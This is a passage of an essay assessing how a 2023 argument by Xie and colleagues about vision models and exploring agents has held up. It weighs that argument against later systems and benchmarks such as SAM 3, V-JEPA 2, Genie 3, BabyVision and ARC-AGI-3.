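Even with those faults, the result is awkward for Xie. In 2023 Xie and colleagues doubted that vision would follow language towards one promptable model, because they saw visual tasks as discrete. They wrote that there is no intermediate task between segmentation and tracking, so training a model on both might be little better than training two models. Veo 3 avoided this problem by learning to continue videos, without needing to explore an environment. Removing noise from a picture was the only perceptual task in the study that was part of its training.

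Meta's Segment Anything series became more general by a more old-fashioned route. The 2023 model could outline an object but not name it, and Xie and colleagues suspected that it had over-fitted to outlining. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a successor that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", outlines every match in a picture and follows each one through a video. It first estimates whether the thing appears anywhere in the picture, then whether each candidate region is an example of it:

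score = p(present) × p(region matches | present).

If the model gives a 90% chance that there is a bus and an 80% chance that a particular region is the bus, the region scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the model gives only a 10% chance that there is a bus, no region can score above 0.1, however much it looks like a bus.

SAM 3 scored 54.1 on a test with three human annotators for each picture and phrase, compared with 24.6 for the strongest earlier system and an estimated 72.8 for people. Most of the gain came from data. People first checked 4.3 million pairs of pictures and phrases. Carion and colleagues then used those decisions to train language models as checkers, so that people could work on the hard cases. The next stage added 122 million pairs. They also held back all pictures of food and drink, then later taught the model that subject with only machine-checked labels. Its results eventually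 caught up with those from human-checked labels.

Labelling pictures is the kind of proxy task that Xie had called dying, but SAM 3 suggests that it could still yield substantial progress once machines could do most of the labelling. The process includes some feedback, since the developers look for pictures on which the current model fails and train the next version on them, but the model never changes a scene or chooses a viewpoint.

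SAM 3 also gives some support to Xie's point about discrete tasks. It uses separate parts for detection and tracking, because a detector should treat all school buses alike and a tracker must tell them apart. It also can't handle long or indirect requests by itself, so Carion and colleagues had a language model propose phrases, look at the resulting outlines and try again. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, the combined system scored 77.0 on a test of segmentation that requires reasoning, up from the previous best of 65.0.

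### How well do the leading models see?

Multimodal models, which take both text and pictures, have improved fast on tests of basic vision. *BabyVision* (Liang Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that children have before they can talk much, using 388 questions of 22 kinds. In January 2026 the best model scored 49.7% and adults scored 94.1%. By June, the score-tracking site LLM Stats listed a model at 68.5%.

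Image-generation models did much worse when they had to draw the answers. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, all of them failed completely at BabyVision's maze and line-connecting tasks. They included Nano Banana Pro, although an earlier Nano Banana had matched or beaten Veo 3 on the rectangular mazes in the DeepMind study. Success on one set of mazes is evidently weak evidence of a general ability to solve them.

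Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* is a more spatial test, in which a model draws the floor plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both score 0.586, on a scale where random plans get 0 and perfect ones get 1. A person would normally work out how rooms connect by walking through them, but the model matches the human baseline using still photographs.

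People are still far better than models at working out what a picture implies. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) asks open-ended questions about causes, physical situations, social scenes and things out of view. People passed 93.1% of the test in October 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, passed 53.6% at its highest reasoning setting. A lack of experience in the world, which Xie might blame, may not explain the whole gap. One question asks for the hidden label on a beaker when the labels on its neighbours form an arithmetic progression, and it's hard to see how interacting with an environment would help a model answer it.

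Inspecting an image more often does not reliably improve results either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models tools for inspecting scientific images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only 60% to its 59%. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%. However, this only partly tests Xie's idea, because zooming in can enlarge what the camera captured but can't show the back of an object.

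### Learning what actions do

The closest thing to Xie's pipeline on a real robot is V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues at Meta described in 2025. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict an abstract summary of the hidden parts of a clip, rather than every pixel. This is one answer to the problem of scoring predicted frames, which had troubled Xie since 2021, though the summary may leave out details that matter.

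They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, together with the arms' movements. That is about one hour for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video. Given a summary z of the present view and a series of actions, the network predicts a summary of the later view. To reach a goal shown in a picture, with summary z_g, the robot looks for the actions that minimise

|P(z, a₁, …, a_T) − z_g|,

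where P is the prediction. It carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

Meta reported that robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed unfamiliar objects with success rates of 65% to 80%, although neither laboratory had supplied training data. The arms needed pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the final goal, and results depended on the camera's position. Moving a cup across a table is also a much simpler task than going out to buy coffee.

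V-JEPA 2 supports half of Xie's argument. The system could not learn from ordinary video what its own arm would do, so it needed some data that linked actions to results. However, those data came from recordings of robots steered by people. The system never tried actions itself during training, whereas Xie and colleagues wanted the agent to explore for itself. The robot experiment suggests that a small set of such recordings can be enough for simple handling. It is much less clear whether they are enough for long errands, where an agent's mistakes lead it into situations that no operator recorded.

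Large-scale exploration needs environments to explore. In 2023, these were either scanned from real places, as in the Habitat project's more than 200 scenes, or generated by a program, as in ProcTHOR. Scans look real, but there are few of them. Programs can generate unlimited rooms, though adding more soon brings little benefit.

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, partly removes that trade-off. A user describes a place in words, and the model generates it at 24 frames a second in response to the user's movements. The worlds can look realistic, and there is no fixed limit on their number. However, they stayed consistent for only a few minutes, too short a time for the 20-minute coffee errand, and the range of possible actions was narrow.

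Genie 3 also reverses the order of Xie's pipeline, because its environment is a model that has already learned to predict frames. If this approach works, interactive environments can be built from passive video, and the two sides of the argument are less opposed than they seemed in 2023.

DeepMind put SIMA, an agent it had developed for video games, into Genie 3's worlds and gave it goals to pursue. This showed that an agent could act in those worlds, but the missing step is to show that practice there makes a robot better in a real kitchen. Xie and colleagues had warned that simulated worlds differ from real ones both in appearance and in how other agents behave. In a generated world, an agent may also learn from the generator's mistakes, such as a cup that disappears when nobody is looking at it.

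### Success in game grids

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions. A system must try actions, notice what changes and infer both the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. Astra reached 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

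This is strong evidence that models built around language can learn from interaction in an unfamiliar environment. In 2023 it was reasonable to think that chat was the only environment they could handle. Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points, which also shows how much depends on the software around the model, such as what it lets the model keep from earlier moves.

The games provide much less evidence about vision. Their grids have at most 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels has 75 times as many points, and none of them is marked as part of a wall or a key. Nothing in the games is blurred or half hidden, an action either happens or doesn't, and a program can give the model the whole scene as a list of numbers. A system could therefore finish every game and still misjudge how far away a kerb is. The scores also don't show how the models learned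 to explore. If they learned through practice in similar games, that would support Xie's view that agents should train in environments, while skills carried over from text would count against it.

### Two forecasts about scale

Xie and colleagues also made two forecasts, cautioning that their views on research directions were personal and might be wrong. The first was that pre-trained vision models should have orders of magnitude more parameters (adjustable weights) than language models, because vision includes language. So far this looks wrong. V-JEPA 2's video network has about a billion parameters, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. A much larger vision model may exist, since Google has not published the size of Veo 3. But the leading multimodal models mostly handle text and pictures in one system, so they have no separate vision model to compare.

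The reasoning was also weak. Even if vision included language, this would imply only that a complete vision model must be at least as capable as a language model, not that it must be a hundred times as large.

The second forecast, that vision would need orders of magnitude more instruction data than chatbots had, has held up better, at least if labelled examples count as instruction data. SAM 3's main image collection drew on about 146 million image-phrase pairs over its first three stages. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) offers 2.015 million samples for teaching and testing reasoning in video, about 157 times as many as nine earlier datasets combined. OpenAI has not said how many instructions it used for GPT-4, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio.

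But these are mostly narrow exercises, and Xie and colleagues had in mind instructions for agents that explore, fetch things and talk to people. Veo 3 performed its 62 tasks without any such training, and V-JEPA 2 needed only a few days' worth of robot video. Neither could run an errand, so the forecast may still be right for the agents Xie had in mind.

### Has Xie returned to the argument?

A search found no later paper or statement in which Xie revisits the 2023 thesis. No title in dblp's list of Xie's papers up to October 2025 addresses it directly, but many concern building three-dimensional scenes, which the pipeline's first stage requires. The most suggestive is *WorldGrow: Generating Infinite 3D World*, from October 2025. However, Xie had been publishing on 3D scenes since at least 2022, so this may be an older interest rather than an attempt to carry out the plan. Other recent titles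 deal with long videos and with adding visual experts to multimodal language models.
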